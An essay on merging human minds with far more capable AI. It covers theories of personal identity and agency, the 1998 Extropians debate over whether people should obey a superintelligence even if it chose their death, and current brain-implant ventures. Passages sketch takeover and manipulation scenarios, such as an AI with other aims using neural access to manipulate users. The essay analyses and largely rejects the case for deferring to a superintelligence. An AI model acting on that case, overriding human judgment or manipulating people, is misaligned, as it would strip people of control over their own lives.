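# Merging with a Far More Capable Intelligence: Whether It Is Desirable and What Becomes of Identity and Agency

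## What merging with a greater intelligence means

Merging with a greater intelligence means connecting a human mind to a far more capable intelligence so closely that the two begin to think or act as one. Merging comes in degrees. Its proponents argue that people should improve their minds this way. Most versions of the proposal involve an artificial intelligence, while others involve a collective of linked human minds.

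In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, a philosophical case for collective minds, Danaher and Petersen trace the idea of linking brains back at least to the writer Arthur C. Clarke in 1962, and they name Elon Musk's Neuralink among the projects that have taken it up. In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Schneider (2019) describes the usual argument for merging with AI, which is that people must enhance their brains to keep up with machines, or else lose their jobs to them or fall victim to a hostile one. Schneider, who is wary of merging, imagines someone who adds a chip to improve her working memory, years later adds another that connects her to the internet, and keeps adding enhancements until it is unclear whether she still exists.

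### How close a merger can get

A phone that holds someone's diary takes over part of her memory, but it is still a tool because she reads it with her eyes and can put it down. Danaher and Petersen think the gradual move towards closer union starts at about this point, with parents texting each other about who will fetch a sick child and companies managing large projects with software.

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both, bypassing the hands and eyes. Simple ones already exist. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), seven people used a headset to control a computer by imagining movements. Danaher and Petersen imagine a much better one, a small button on the skull that lets a woman at a party think a sentence and have her husband hear it privately. Although the link is direct, the thought still travels as a sentence,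 and he can ignore it.

An exocortex, a hypothetical artificial extension of the brain that works as one more part of it, would remove the need to communicate in sentences. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider what would follow if such artificial connections joined two or more brains. The result might be only better communication, or, at the other extreme, the minds might fuse into one. There may therefore be no particular device that marks where communication ends and fusion begins, only increasing degrees of connection.

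The remaining possibility is absorption into a collective. Danaher and Petersen use "hivemind" both for any group whose members together form a further agent and for the extreme case, in which the members have dissolved and nobody could recover them as separate beings. It is clearer to call any such group a "collective mind" and keep "hive mind" for the extreme case, though Danaher and Petersen doubt that a sharp line separates the two.

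### Why the gap in capability matters

Any of these links could join a person to an AI, to another person or to a group. Two people who link up have similar abilities, and each can follow most of what the other is thinking. A superintelligence, by contrast, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Sauchelli uses in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. Sauchelli argues that people could hardly stop such a system if it pursued ends that were bad for them, because it would be so much better than they are at achieving its ends. The argument is about a machine separate from people, but connecting it to someone's brain doesn't obviously improve her position, since she would still have to notice a plan and understand it before she could object.

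The gap also affects how far a merger has to go. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects that people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, either by replacing the brain piece by piece or by scanning it and loading the result into a computer. This is a problem for the defensive argument, because someone who takes one chip to keep up has the same reason to take the next, until there is no brain left to replace.

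A far more capable intelligence need not have good aims. Sauchelli uses "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching ends, whatever they are, and separates it from what one might call superwisdom. Bostrom's definition also leaves open whether the system has any experiences.

### Four questions

Merging raises four questions, and answering one does not answer the others: whether people would choose it, whether the person who merges survives, who acts afterwards, and whether the result is good. Danaher and Petersen distinguish the first question from the last. They find it hard to imagine people refusing a convenient brain-to-brain link, because people are already so hungry for connection, but they add that being tempted by the link does not make people right to accept it.

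Survival and agency are also separate questions, as an example from Danaher and Petersen illustrates. A critic might say that nobody can validly consent to join a hive mind, just as nobody can validly consent to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that a slave loses her freedom but survives with her sense of being an individual intact, which is part of what makes slavery terrible, whereas a person who dissolves into a hive mind has no such sense left to suffer with. They compare her choice to voluntary euthanasia, except that parts of her, including some of her sentience, continue inside the collective. If they are right, the slave still exists but cannot direct her own life, while the person who merged no longer exists but has left something of value behind. Both might have agreed beforehand, so knowing that someone would choose a merger tells us little about the other three answers.

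### What it takes to survive

Schneider worries that enhancements might leave us "no longer the same person", a phrase with two meanings that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry separates. Suppose a woman loses much of her memory and her character changes dramatically. Her friends may say that she has become a different person, but they assume that she still exists and mean only that she is a different sort of person. Numerical identity means being one and the same individual at two times, so the question there is whether she still exists at all. A merger could transform someone beyond recognition while she remains numerically the same, or it could produce a perfect likeness of her after she has ceased to exist.

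Which of these has happened depends on what persons are, and philosophers disagree about that.

Most philosophers writing on personal identity since the early twentieth century have favoured psychological accounts, on which a person survives as whoever inherits her mental life in the right way. Direct links of memory, belief, intention and character make up psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees. Overlapping chains of strong connectedness make up psychological continuity, so an old woman can be the same person as a student whose life she has forgotten, provided she still remembered it in middle age.

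Bodily accounts say that a person's survival depends on their body or organism. The best-known is animalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2014) describes as the view that each of us is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens* and persists as animals do. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, an animalist would have to say that you stayed behind without a brain. Animalists generally admit that this is hard to accept, but think the arguments that we are animals outweigh it.

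Patternists hold that a person is a pattern of information processing and survives wherever the pattern continues, in neurons or in chips. This view is closely related to the psychological account of personal identity, whose supporters disagree about whether a person can move between brains this way. If a machine copied the entire state of your brain into another brain and wiped the original, Sydney Shoemaker would say that you had moved, while Peter Unger would say that you had not.

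Schechtman (2017), in *Personal identity*, lists narrative accounts among the newer alternatives. On these accounts, a person's identity depends on her life forming a coherent story. Sauchelli treats this as a variety of the psychological account that requires mental states to have a narrative structure as well as causal links. An obvious difficulty is that the philosopher Galen Strawson reports that he does not experience his own life as a story at all.

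Chalmers suggests that keeping up with a greater intelligence would mean giving up the biological core. A patternist can welcome this as the same person continuing in better hardware, but an animalist would say that the person dies with the organism, even if what remains talks like her.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people in this argument were wrong to focus on identity, because it is not what matters in survival. A person can live with one cerebral hemisphere, so suppose surgeons transplant one of yours into an empty head and destroy the other. On a psychological account, you survive. Now suppose they transplant both, into two heads. Each of the people who wake up is psychologically continuous with you, but you cannot be identical with both, because they are two different people. The most common answer is that you are neither, so the operation has ended your existence. Yet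 it seems absurd to beg the surgeons to destroy one hemisphere so that you can survive as the other. Parfit concluded that you have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically connected or continuous with you, whether or not that person is you.

David Lewis disputed this, holding that two people had shared the body all along and the operation only separated them. Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks have defended the importance of identity directly. Parfit's claim matters for merging because fusion poses the same puzzle in reverse, with two people each continuous with one later mind. If Parfit is right, the important question is how much of a person's mental life would survive the merger, not whether the resulting mind would still be that person. Even on his view, a merger that preserved almost nothing of a person's memories and aims would be about as bad as death.

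### Agency and the feeling of agency

Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them for one's own reasons. Philosophers often start with a less demanding definition. In the standard conception, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, an agent is anything that can act intentionally, which usually means acting for a reason. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons also have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. In Frankfurt's term, she identifies with a desire when she wants to have it and wants it to move her to act.

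One possible test for a merged mind is whether the person endorses the aims she now acts on. This works reasonably well when the greater intelligence only gives her new wants, since she can examine and disown them. But if it also shapes her view of which wants are worth having, she would sincerely endorse any want it gave her, which makes the test unreliable.

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action oneself. It seems to come partly from the way the brain controls movement. The brain predicts the sensations a movement will produce and compares them with the actual sensations, and a match helps produce the feeling of agency. The 2026 review *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* distinguishes this immediate feeling from a later judgement that one caused the action, which also draws on beliefs and context.

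People's sense of agency can overstate or understate their actual control. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, note that people often feel in control when they have no control. They also report that when people see an AI as more of an agent, they tend to feel less like agents themselves, even if their actual control has not changed. All seven people who used the headset described only partial or low control, and they attributed some of the control to the computer. They may well have been right, but seven people's impressions of an early device cannot alone establish how much control they had.

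*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) divides the feeling of agency into three stages: deciding, moving, and bringing about an effect. Researchers have mostly studied the last stage, with tasks such as pressing a button that sounds a tone, and have almost never measured the feeling of having made the decision oneself. Kong thinks generative AI makes this gap urgent because it can influence people while they are still making up their minds. The scheme is a proposal that has yet to be tested, but it raises a worrying possibility about merging. Someone joined to a stronger mind might move her own hand, get the result she intended, and feel in charge throughout, while carrying out a decision that originated elsewhere.

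### Two scales of unity

As a person merges with a more capable intelligence, it becomes harder to say how many agents or subjects of experience there are. Danaher and Petersen measure agency and experience on separate scales. Rational unity is the degree to which several minds share beliefs, aims and deliberation and so form one agent. Phenomenal unity (they write "phenomenological") is the degree to which several minds share one stream of experience. A group's position on each scale depends on how much its members share and for how long.

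A close couple can rank fairly high on the rational scale because they plan together and rely on each other's judgement for years. Danaher and Petersen point out that quarrels don't undo this, since a single person has conflicting desires too. The couple rank near the bottom of the phenomenal scale because, even in sex, each feels only their own sensations.

A company also has goals and makes plans that are not simply those of any one employee. But rational unity in large groups is often weak and short-lived, so most companies probably rank below a close couple. Companies also seem to have no phenomenal unity, though the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. In that case, very large groups might rank higher than they seem to.

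A hive mind ranks high on both scales because its members deliberate and feel as one. Danaher and Petersen regard this combination as the most radical break with present life.

Rational unity and shared experience can vary independently. A company has some rational unity but no shared experience. To illustrate the reverse, Danaher and Petersen imagine a grandmother who watches through a parent's eyes as the baby takes its first steps. The grandmother and parent would share that experience but might still disagree about everything to do with raising the child.

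The split between shared beliefs and shared experience may be sharper with an AI partner. Schneider thinks it safest for now to treat sophisticated intelligence and consciousness as separate ideas, because nobody knows whether machines can have experiences. If they can't, a person could share every belief and plan with her partner and still be the only one of the two who felt anything.

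## The 1998 debate on deferring to a superior intelligence

In December 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list argued about whether people should hand over their moral decisions to a superintelligence, even if it might decide to kill them. The list served a movement whose members, according to the Ottawa Citizen (1995), wanted to overcome biological limits and end death. The movement's founder, More (2003), defined "extropy" in *Principles of Extropy* as a system's intelligence, order and vitality, and its capacity and drive to improve.

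Members already knew the subject well. That September they had held two weeks of open discussion on the list about the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Many on the list thought nobody could predict what would happen after it. Robin Hanson introduces the discussion in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

The December thread was called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?". Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He later became one of the best-known people warning that such a system could kill everybody. Paul Hughes wanted to become far more intelligent himself, provided he survived the process. Nick Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence Sauchelli borrows, was then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics.

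### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky wanted to do the right thing, and he thought that finding out what is right takes intelligence. He therefore felt obliged to create "a higher intelligence to accept orders from", in a phrase that Hughes (1998) quoted back to him. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral questions have real answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion.
2. No human being knows what the answers are.
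3. A superintelligence could find them, or at least has a much better chance than people do.
4. Having found them, it would act on them.
5. So people should create a superintelligence and accept its verdict, even if the verdict is that they should die.

He defended the first premise on practical grounds, arguing that if moral questions have no real answers, nobody is wrong to behave as though they do. When another member, Alejandro Dubrovsky, objected that the answers might be real but differ between observers, Yudkowsky (1998) agreed and said he should have written "opinion-independent".

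Yudkowsky's second premise came from his distrust of human motives. He told Hughes that someone who puts survival first is serving evolution's goals rather than his own (Yudkowsky, 1998). In a passage quoted by Fabulich (1998), he added that people do not perceive moral value and cannot test it by experiment. He thought the human brain was probably incapable of either.

Yudkowsky also had to deal with the possibility that nothing matters. Suppose something matters with probability *p*, and that if it does, building a superintelligence is better than not building one by some amount *d*. If nothing matters, the difference is zero, so the expected difference is *p* × *d*. As long as *p* isn't zero, the choice depends only on whether *d* is positive or negative. Yudkowsky could therefore ignore the possibility that nothing matters, but he still had to show that *d* is positive. That depends on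 a superintelligence finding the right answers and acting on them, and he gave much less support for this claim.

Dubrovsky pointed out that discovering the meaning of life might itself be bad. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would learn whether life was good or bad and act correctly either way. But this again assumes that it would act on what it learned.

Yudkowsky (1998) said that he would defer to superintelligence even if he knew that the result would be "our death". He did not propose to kill anyone himself, and he thought that people should leave such decisions to superintelligence because people had a "dismal record" with that kind of reasoning. He said that he would be unable to decide whether the Cro-Magnons should have exterminated the Neanderthals.

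### The probabilities

Hughes was 99.9% certain of his own awareness and less certain of everything else, so he could not see why Yudkowsky would put an unknowable Singularity first. Yudkowsky replied that he gave a Singularity a 30% to 80% chance of happening, and at most a 95% chance that his own conscious experience existed. Assuming that meaning and reality exist, he was 98% confident that the Singularity would be good but only 40% confident that human awareness is good. Without that assumption, he was about 92% confident in his reasoning.

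Yudkowsky thought Hughes was confusing certainty with value. Yudkowsky was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but he preferred superintelligence. He was right, because being sure that you are conscious doesn't show that your consciousness is worth more than something you are less sure of.

The 98% is harder to defend. Someone who has no idea what is valuable can't have judged the likely results of a Singularity to be good. The figure can only reflect Yudkowsky's confidence that a superintelligence would do the right thing, which was the point in dispute.

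### Deferring is not merging

Hughes asked whether the higher intelligence might develop inside a person instead of giving orders from outside, and which Yudkowsky would prefer. Yudkowsky replied that it made no difference to him, because what mattered was that the intelligence should exist. He would have been content for people to grow slowly into superintelligent beings, but his argument for obeying a superintelligence didn't require it, because a person can obey one while remaining entirely separate from it.

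It is still relevant to merging because a person could give the same reason for joining her mind to a greater one, that the greater mind would know better than she does what she ought to want.

Hughes hoped to become part of something more intelligent, provided that this meant "a transformation of my ego rather than a deletion of it". He would rather spend a long life failing to perfect himself as an individual than join a collective that might be more satisfying. He would also reject any logic that required his death.

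The two men might nevertheless have supported the same policy. Yudkowsky believed that delay was dangerous because advancing technology would make it easier and easier for a small group to destroy the world. Hughes agreed that if only a rapid Singularity could save people, anyone who wanted to live should support one. Yudkowsky replied that nothing else could save them. They still disagreed about what to do if a Singularity was going to kill them.

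### What people already know about morality

Bostrom (1998) disputed the premise that nobody knows what is right. He argued that people can be ignorant of the details of morality and still know some of it, and that probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. Anyone who knows even a few such things can weigh them against the benefits of a Singularity. Bostrom felt fairly sure that it would be right to wait one year for the Singularity if waiting would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it.

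Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that his argument would fail if this premise were false, but said he didn't *know* that torture was wrong. He put the probability that it wasn't right at 90% or more, and said he would "cheerfully shoot" the torturer. He would decide about the year's delay based on how it affected the chance of a Singularity. Bostrom replied that knowing something doesn't require complete certainty, and Yudkowsky then declared them "basically in agreement".

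They agreed less than he thought. A 90% probability that torture is wrong is enough for Bostrom's argument. If torture is probably wrong, then killing everyone is probably wrong too, and this has to count against any plan that risks it. Yudkowsky can't ignore this because he isn't certain.

Yudkowsky also replied that such obligations could be left to the superintelligence. If people's survival really matters, he argued, it will see this and protect them. But people have to decide whether to wait a year before there is a superintelligence to consult. He also conceded that if such minds turned out not to be bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way of finding out except by trying, which is a poor way to test the premise when failure could kill everyone.

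The deeper disagreement was about whether human values could be mistaken as a whole. Bostrom did not think it mattered that people's desire to survive had evolved, since "good" is a word in a human language and its meaning naturally has something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky replied that someone could have defended the flat Earth in the same way five hundred years earlier. But people can correct a mistake about the Earth's shape by observing the Earth. Yudkowsky had said that people cannot observe moral value, so if a superintelligence disagreed with them, they could not tell whether it had corrected their error or wanted something else.

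### Hughes's question about the Borg

Two days after Bostrom's objection, Hughes (1998) asked Yudkowsky whether he would carry on as he was or let the Borg assimilate him if they arrived that day. The Borg are a fictional collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs other species and their technology in pursuit of what it calls "Perfection". Hughes considered them further along the path to a Singularity than humanity was.

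The question is awkward for anyone who holds Yudkowsky's premises. He could say yes, on the grounds that the Borg know better. He could say that they are powerful but not intelligent enough to have found the right answers, although it is hard to see how he would know this with no idea of the answers himself. Or he could appeal to his view that some acts are probably wrong and refuse to join because the Borg commit them. This last reply is the most sensible, but it would let him refuse a superintelligence for the same reason.

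Hughes's reason for refusing was weaker. He wanted to reach higher intelligence on his own terms, like the Organians, another advanced species in *Star Trek*. He argued that both paths might have an infinite payoff, so he would choose the one that kept his self-awareness, the thing he was surest of. Infinite payoffs can't justify that choice, because any chance of one, large or small, has infinite expected value. By appealing to certainty, he also repeated the mistake Yudkowsky had already pointed out. Hughes could simply have said that he valued his continued existence and had seen no good reason to stop.

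### The reptilian mind

The argument resumed in January 1999 in a thread called "Singularity: Just Say No!". Anders Sandberg, who has also written an essay on hive minds, found it ironic that people kept proposing collectives. Sandberg (1999) remarked that a human mind is already something of a collective of semi-independent brain systems. He expected extending individual minds to be easier than connecting minds that had evolved to be separate.

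A reply posted the same day, which survives without its author's name, used this picture of the mind to argue for merging. In its analogy, reptilian minds look ahead in horror to the day when a mammalian cortex will dominate them, and they might expect to lose their individuality. Yet people who have both parts find that the newer one brings more understanding and a fuller experience. The reply concluded that our present minds might likewise become parts of "a much larger and richer whole", and that we should welcome this.

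The analogy shows that something can look like domination beforehand and like an improvement afterwards. But the judgement that it was an improvement comes from the integrated mind, which gained from the change. Presumably no one could ask the reptilian part for its view.

Whether the reptilian part of the brain lost anything to the cortex depends on whether it had interests of its own. Each human being grows up with the whole brain, so no earlier individual existed whose plans the cortex could frustrate. Someone considering a merger already has plans and people she loves, and she can object.

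Older drives do persist in people, and the rest of the mind often overrules them. When a dieter turns down cake although she is hungry, we don't think she has wronged her hunger, because we don't think of hunger as somebody. If a merged person became like that hunger, a drive the larger mind could satisfy or ignore, perhaps nothing would be left in her for the larger mind to wrong. But this is the outcome Hughes feared. If she instead remained a subject with interests of her own, the larger mind could harm her by overruling them, and the reptilian case gives no reason to think it wouldn't.

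Another member, Chris Wolcomb, raised the simpler objection that the cortex was built on top of what was already there, whereas a Singularity was just as likely to erase people as to extend them (quoted in Brown, 1999). Billy Brown thought the speed of a Singularity would depend on facts outside human control, such as how hard it is to increase intelligence. He believed people could make much difference only by ensuring that the first AIs were sane.

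### Intelligence and good aims

Yudkowsky's argument fails mainly because greater intelligence doesn't by itself bring better aims. Hughes (1998) said early on that more speed and complexity would not necessarily produce a wiser entity. Even if a superintelligence worked out what is right, it might not care. A skilled con artist can understand exactly how much her victims will suffer and take their money anyway.

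For a time Yudkowsky thought he could show that this gap would close. In February 1999 he told Bostrom that posthumans would reason their way to their own goals whatever goals they started with, and that he had a formal result showing this (Yudkowsky, 1999). The result assumed that either some goals have value or none do. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that this leaves out goals that have value for only one agent. If such goals exist, a superintelligence could reason perfectly about its own goals and still be unable to tell people anything about theirs.

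Later that day Yudkowsky (1999) answered that he had separated his design from the idea of objective morality. The AI would assume only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" if they liked. That addition greatly weakens the original argument, since people have no obvious reason to die for what is most correct to an AI.

Part of the argument still holds, because a more intelligent adviser could notice consequences and inconsistencies that people miss. Its moral opinions would be worth hearing if people had good reason to think it was seeking the truth and reporting it honestly. Bostrom himself wanted humanity to become better at working out what to do, eventually by building superintelligence, but only after people had thought about what could go wrong and how they might survive. These are reasons to consult a greater intelligence, but people would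 also need to know what it wants before obeying it or joining their minds to it.

Yudkowsky changed his mind over several years. A post from September 2000 is evidently his, because its author describes the goal system as his own earlier work. In it he says he now believes that designers could give an AI default goals, which he did not believe two years earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something designers would have to build in, and malevolence as a real possibility.

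He rejected the old argument outright in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, part of a 2008 series of essays on his early mistakes. He writes that he had thought of "should" as a force that would compel any mind that understood it, and had assumed without noticing that whatever compels an arbitrary mind is also what people mean by "right". He also criticized his treatment of meaninglessness. He had pictured value as a substance that a meaningless life lacks. But only differences in value can affect a choice, so the possibility that everything is equally valuable can be ignored just as safely as the possibility that nothing has value.

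The essay criticizes his haste most severely. In 1998 he was willing to proceed on his best guess because he thought delay could be fatal. Ten years later he still understood the fear but no longer accepted it as a reason to build a superintelligence on ideas he did not understand.

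## Plans to merge people with AI, and whether people want it

In the 1998 debate, Paul Hughes hoped to become part of something more intelligent without ceasing to exist, but had no way to do it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil have since proposed connecting people to AI, and investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies working on this.

### What Altman, Musk and Kurzweil propose

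In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called a merge between people and machines "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI should form one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise people might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

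He also thought that the merge had already begun, since people take instructions from their phones and get their opinions from search engines. He thought it might end with electrodes in the brain, or with everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot. Calling such a friendship a merge uses the word very loosely, because a person who confides in a chatbot has not begun to think or act as one with it. Hudson (2017), replying to the essay that December, was fairly sure that the merge had not started.

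Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. In his 2018 interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and he thought AI might do the same to us. Neuralink's long-term aim was "to achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", which he hoped would prevent a monopoly on intelligence. By August 2024 he was talking mainly about speed. Fortune (2024) reported his worry that an AI communicating at terabits per second would get bored waiting for people, who manage a few bits: "It's like talking to a tree." On 30 October 2026 he promised that the output of Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

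Kurzweil has predicted a merger for longer than Altman or Musk. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted the Singularity would come in 2045, and in a 2024 sequel he expected tiny robots to link people's brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup working on a brain-computer interface that needs no surgery. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that he said at the announcement, "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain." He added that the whole point of humans is to "expand who we are". Altman and Musk recommend merging largely because they fear the alternative, but Kurzweil's reason would hold even if AI posed no threat.

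### What exists now

Neuralink's product, Telepathy, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement. When a user with paralysis tries to move her hand, the electrodes record her neurons' activity and software uses it to move a cursor. After a few minutes she can stop thinking about her hand and just think about the cursor, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's own announcements.

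Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the agency has approved the trial but not the implant.

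Participants have used Telepathy to play chess, operate design software and steer a robotic arm. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining the movements of ten fingers. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that in a separate trial for people who have lost their speech, one participant reached 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8%. That is about half the speed of ordinary conversation and well above the roughly 32 words a minute that the BrainGate research project announced in 2024, but it is a preliminary figure from the company about a single person. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster of two people testing another research implant typed 22 words a minute, with far fewer errors.

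Neuralink's Telepathy implant carries signals only from the brain to the computer, so users learn what the computer has done by looking at the screen or listening, like everyone else. Neuralink has designed another implant, Blindsight, to write images into the visual part of the brain, but it has tested this only in monkeys, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Clubic also reports that Musk predicted in July 2024 that a thousand people would have Neuralink implants by 2026.

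The feature that comes closest to merging is still in testing. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* describes a user thinking "Hey Neuralink" to have Grok, the AI from Musk's group of companies, carry out a task for her. This connects her brain to a capable AI, but she is still giving an assistant an order. Noland Arbaugh, the first Neuralink recipient, has something closer to an excellent computer mouse, although *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of him, describes AI "fused right into his brain".

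Other companies hope to avoid brain surgery. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, launched in January 2026 with about $252 million, some of it from OpenAI. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI describes Merge Labs' mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and expects the lab's interfaces to have much higher bandwidth than existing ones. Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, but it has not said what products it will offer.

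A smaller rival, Bridge Neurotech, wants to sell a wearable device that uses ultrasound. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) explains that the ultrasound would bounce off moving red blood cells to measure blood flow, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, so the device will have trouble tracking fast thought.

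Subsense plans for people to inhale magnetic or otherwise charged nanoparticles through the nose and then wear a cap with magnetic coils, which would use the particles to read from neurons or stimulate them. So far the company has experimented on mice and shown a non-working mock-up of the cap.

### The argument that people will merge

None of the three men sets out his case in steps, but the argument from competition runs roughly as follows:

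1. AI will outperform people at nearly everything.
2. People who merge with AI will outcompete people who don't.
3. Those who don't merge will become irrelevant or die out.
4. Merging is better than irrelevance or extinction.
5. So people will choose to merge.

Altman defends the first premise by saying that it is arrogant and unimaginative to assume that people will never build anything smarter than themselves. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks building such a thing is impossible. His answer doesn't establish when it will happen, but the argument still holds if it happens later than expected, so the premise is worth granting.

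The second premise is much less secure. It compares a person who has AI with a person who has none, but somebody without an implant can still talk or type to an AI and get the same answers. The implant helps her compete only if it lets her do something she couldn't do with a phone. Musk argues that it would make her faster, because speech and typing are so slow that they waste most of what a person could do with an AI.

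### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

Engineers measure the speed of a connection in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how many bits per second people handle when they type, move, perceive or remember. Their estimates were usually around 10, even though these activities use very different senses and muscles.

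The figure counts only information that affects the outcome of the task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives typing as an example. Pressing a different key changes the text and so counts as information, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. English text carries only about one bit per character, because the letters already on the page make the next one fairly easy to guess. A fast typist who writes 120 words a minute therefore produces about ten characters, or 10 bits, a second. By the same rough arithmetic, the Neuralink participant who reached 75 words a minute produced about 6 bits a second.

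In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, Musk expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and perhaps a megabit within five years. A megabit per second is a hundred thousand times Zheng and Meister's figure, equivalent to the text of a long novel every second. A cable can easily carry that much, but a person would have to compose text at that rate to fill it.

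The results so far fit the slower estimate. Neuralink says that able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a participant called Nick passed 10 bits per second within his first week. This is a huge gain for a man who can't use his hands, because his body was the bottleneck. An able-bodied person doesn't have that bottleneck, so if Zheng and Meister are right, she has much less to gain from an implant.

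Their estimate doesn't prove that Musk is wrong. It comes from people who were using their hands, mouths and eyes, and Jiang accepts that the brain might form plans or meanings faster than that, though nobody has measured it. If silent thought runs ten times as fast as speech, an implant could make someone's communication ten times faster, but it would still be ten thousand times slower than a megabit per second.

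An implant could also pick up a great deal that its user isn't trying to say. Jiang distinguishes between how much neural activity a device can record, how much it can interpret, and how much the person would recognize and approve as her own message. For example, a woman might start composing a furious reply to her boss and then decide not to send it. A good enough implant could detect the furious words. If it waits for her to decide, it can go no faster than she does, but if it doesn't wait, it could send a message she would have decided against. Predictive software can save her some effort by guessing what she means and letting her confirm it, but phones do this too.

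Directing a capable assistant also takes little information. Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a lot between people who share a language, a history and a situation. The better an AI knows someone's work, the fewer words that person needs to give it a large task. So progress in AI may make a faster link less useful, contrary to what Musk's worry about the tree suggests.

The connection from the AI to the person might matter more, but Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses already take in about a billion bits per second, so a shortage of incoming data is hardly what limits people. An implant also could not simply load a skill into the brain. Jiang points out that a pianist's skill depends on her hands, muscles and hearing, and on years of correcting her mistakes, so her pattern of brain activity would be of little use to someone with different hands. Jiang leaves open whether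 an implant could write facts into the brain, which would be a real advantage if it worked.

On present evidence, the main bottleneck is probably the person's own thinking. If people think far more slowly than an AI, a faster connection won't help very much. Keeping up would mean changing or replacing the part that thinks, as Chalmers expected, which is far more drastic than improving the interface.

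### Whether merging is the only way out

The first premise also counts against the second. If AI outperforms people at nearly everything, then the human part of a merged mind is worse at nearly everything than the artificial part. It is unclear why the hybrid would outcompete an AI that didn't have to wait for a human part, and a firm that wanted to win would presumably remove the human.

One reply is that people and machines can do better together than either does alone. This can happen while each is good at something the other is bad at, but the first premise leaves very few such things. A better reply is that societies might require by law that humans stay in charge, however slow they are. The hybrids would then keep their place because of that law. But a society able to enforce it could presumably protect people without implants too, so nobody would need to merge to stay relevant.

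Altman presents only two outcomes, a successful merge and a slow fade into the background, but people might also build AI that stays separate and serves them, or delay the most dangerous systems. He thinks that the development of superhuman AI "probably cannot be stopped", yet he ends his essay by asking for worldwide coordination, which makes sense only if people can still affect what happens. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* gives a more practical reason for pessimism. It argues that the necessary limits would take an unprecedented amount of government surveillance and coercion, so people will probably gamble instead, and will need to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world. That surveillance and coercion would be a serious drawback of strict limits, but it doesn't show that fusing with machines would give people the grasp they need.

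When the essay appeared, Hudson also noticed that Altman's idea of people accelerating along with machines assumes the machines will want to bring them along. Musk's comparison with other primates has the same weakness. Gorillas live in small habitats because people wanted the rest of the land and were able to take it. A gorilla with a perfect connection to a human brain would understand much more about its situation, but it would still depend on what people wanted to do with the forest.

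A faster link doesn't make the AI share our aims. Altman wants a team whose members care about everyone's well-being, but two parties can exchange information and still want different things. Defenders of merging could reply that an AI with direct access to people's reactions would learn what they value far more accurately than it could from their words. That might well help an AI that was already trying to serve them, but an AI with other aims could use the same access to manipulate them. Jiang expects future implants to detect emotions and preferences before a person is willing to report them.

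Altman's own examples of the merge are not encouraging. His evidence that it has begun is that phones "control us", and he admits that he finds it very hard to resist the algorithms. If this is the early stage of the merge, machines are directing what people do. He may be exaggerating that control, but if so, he is also exaggerating how far the merge has progressed.

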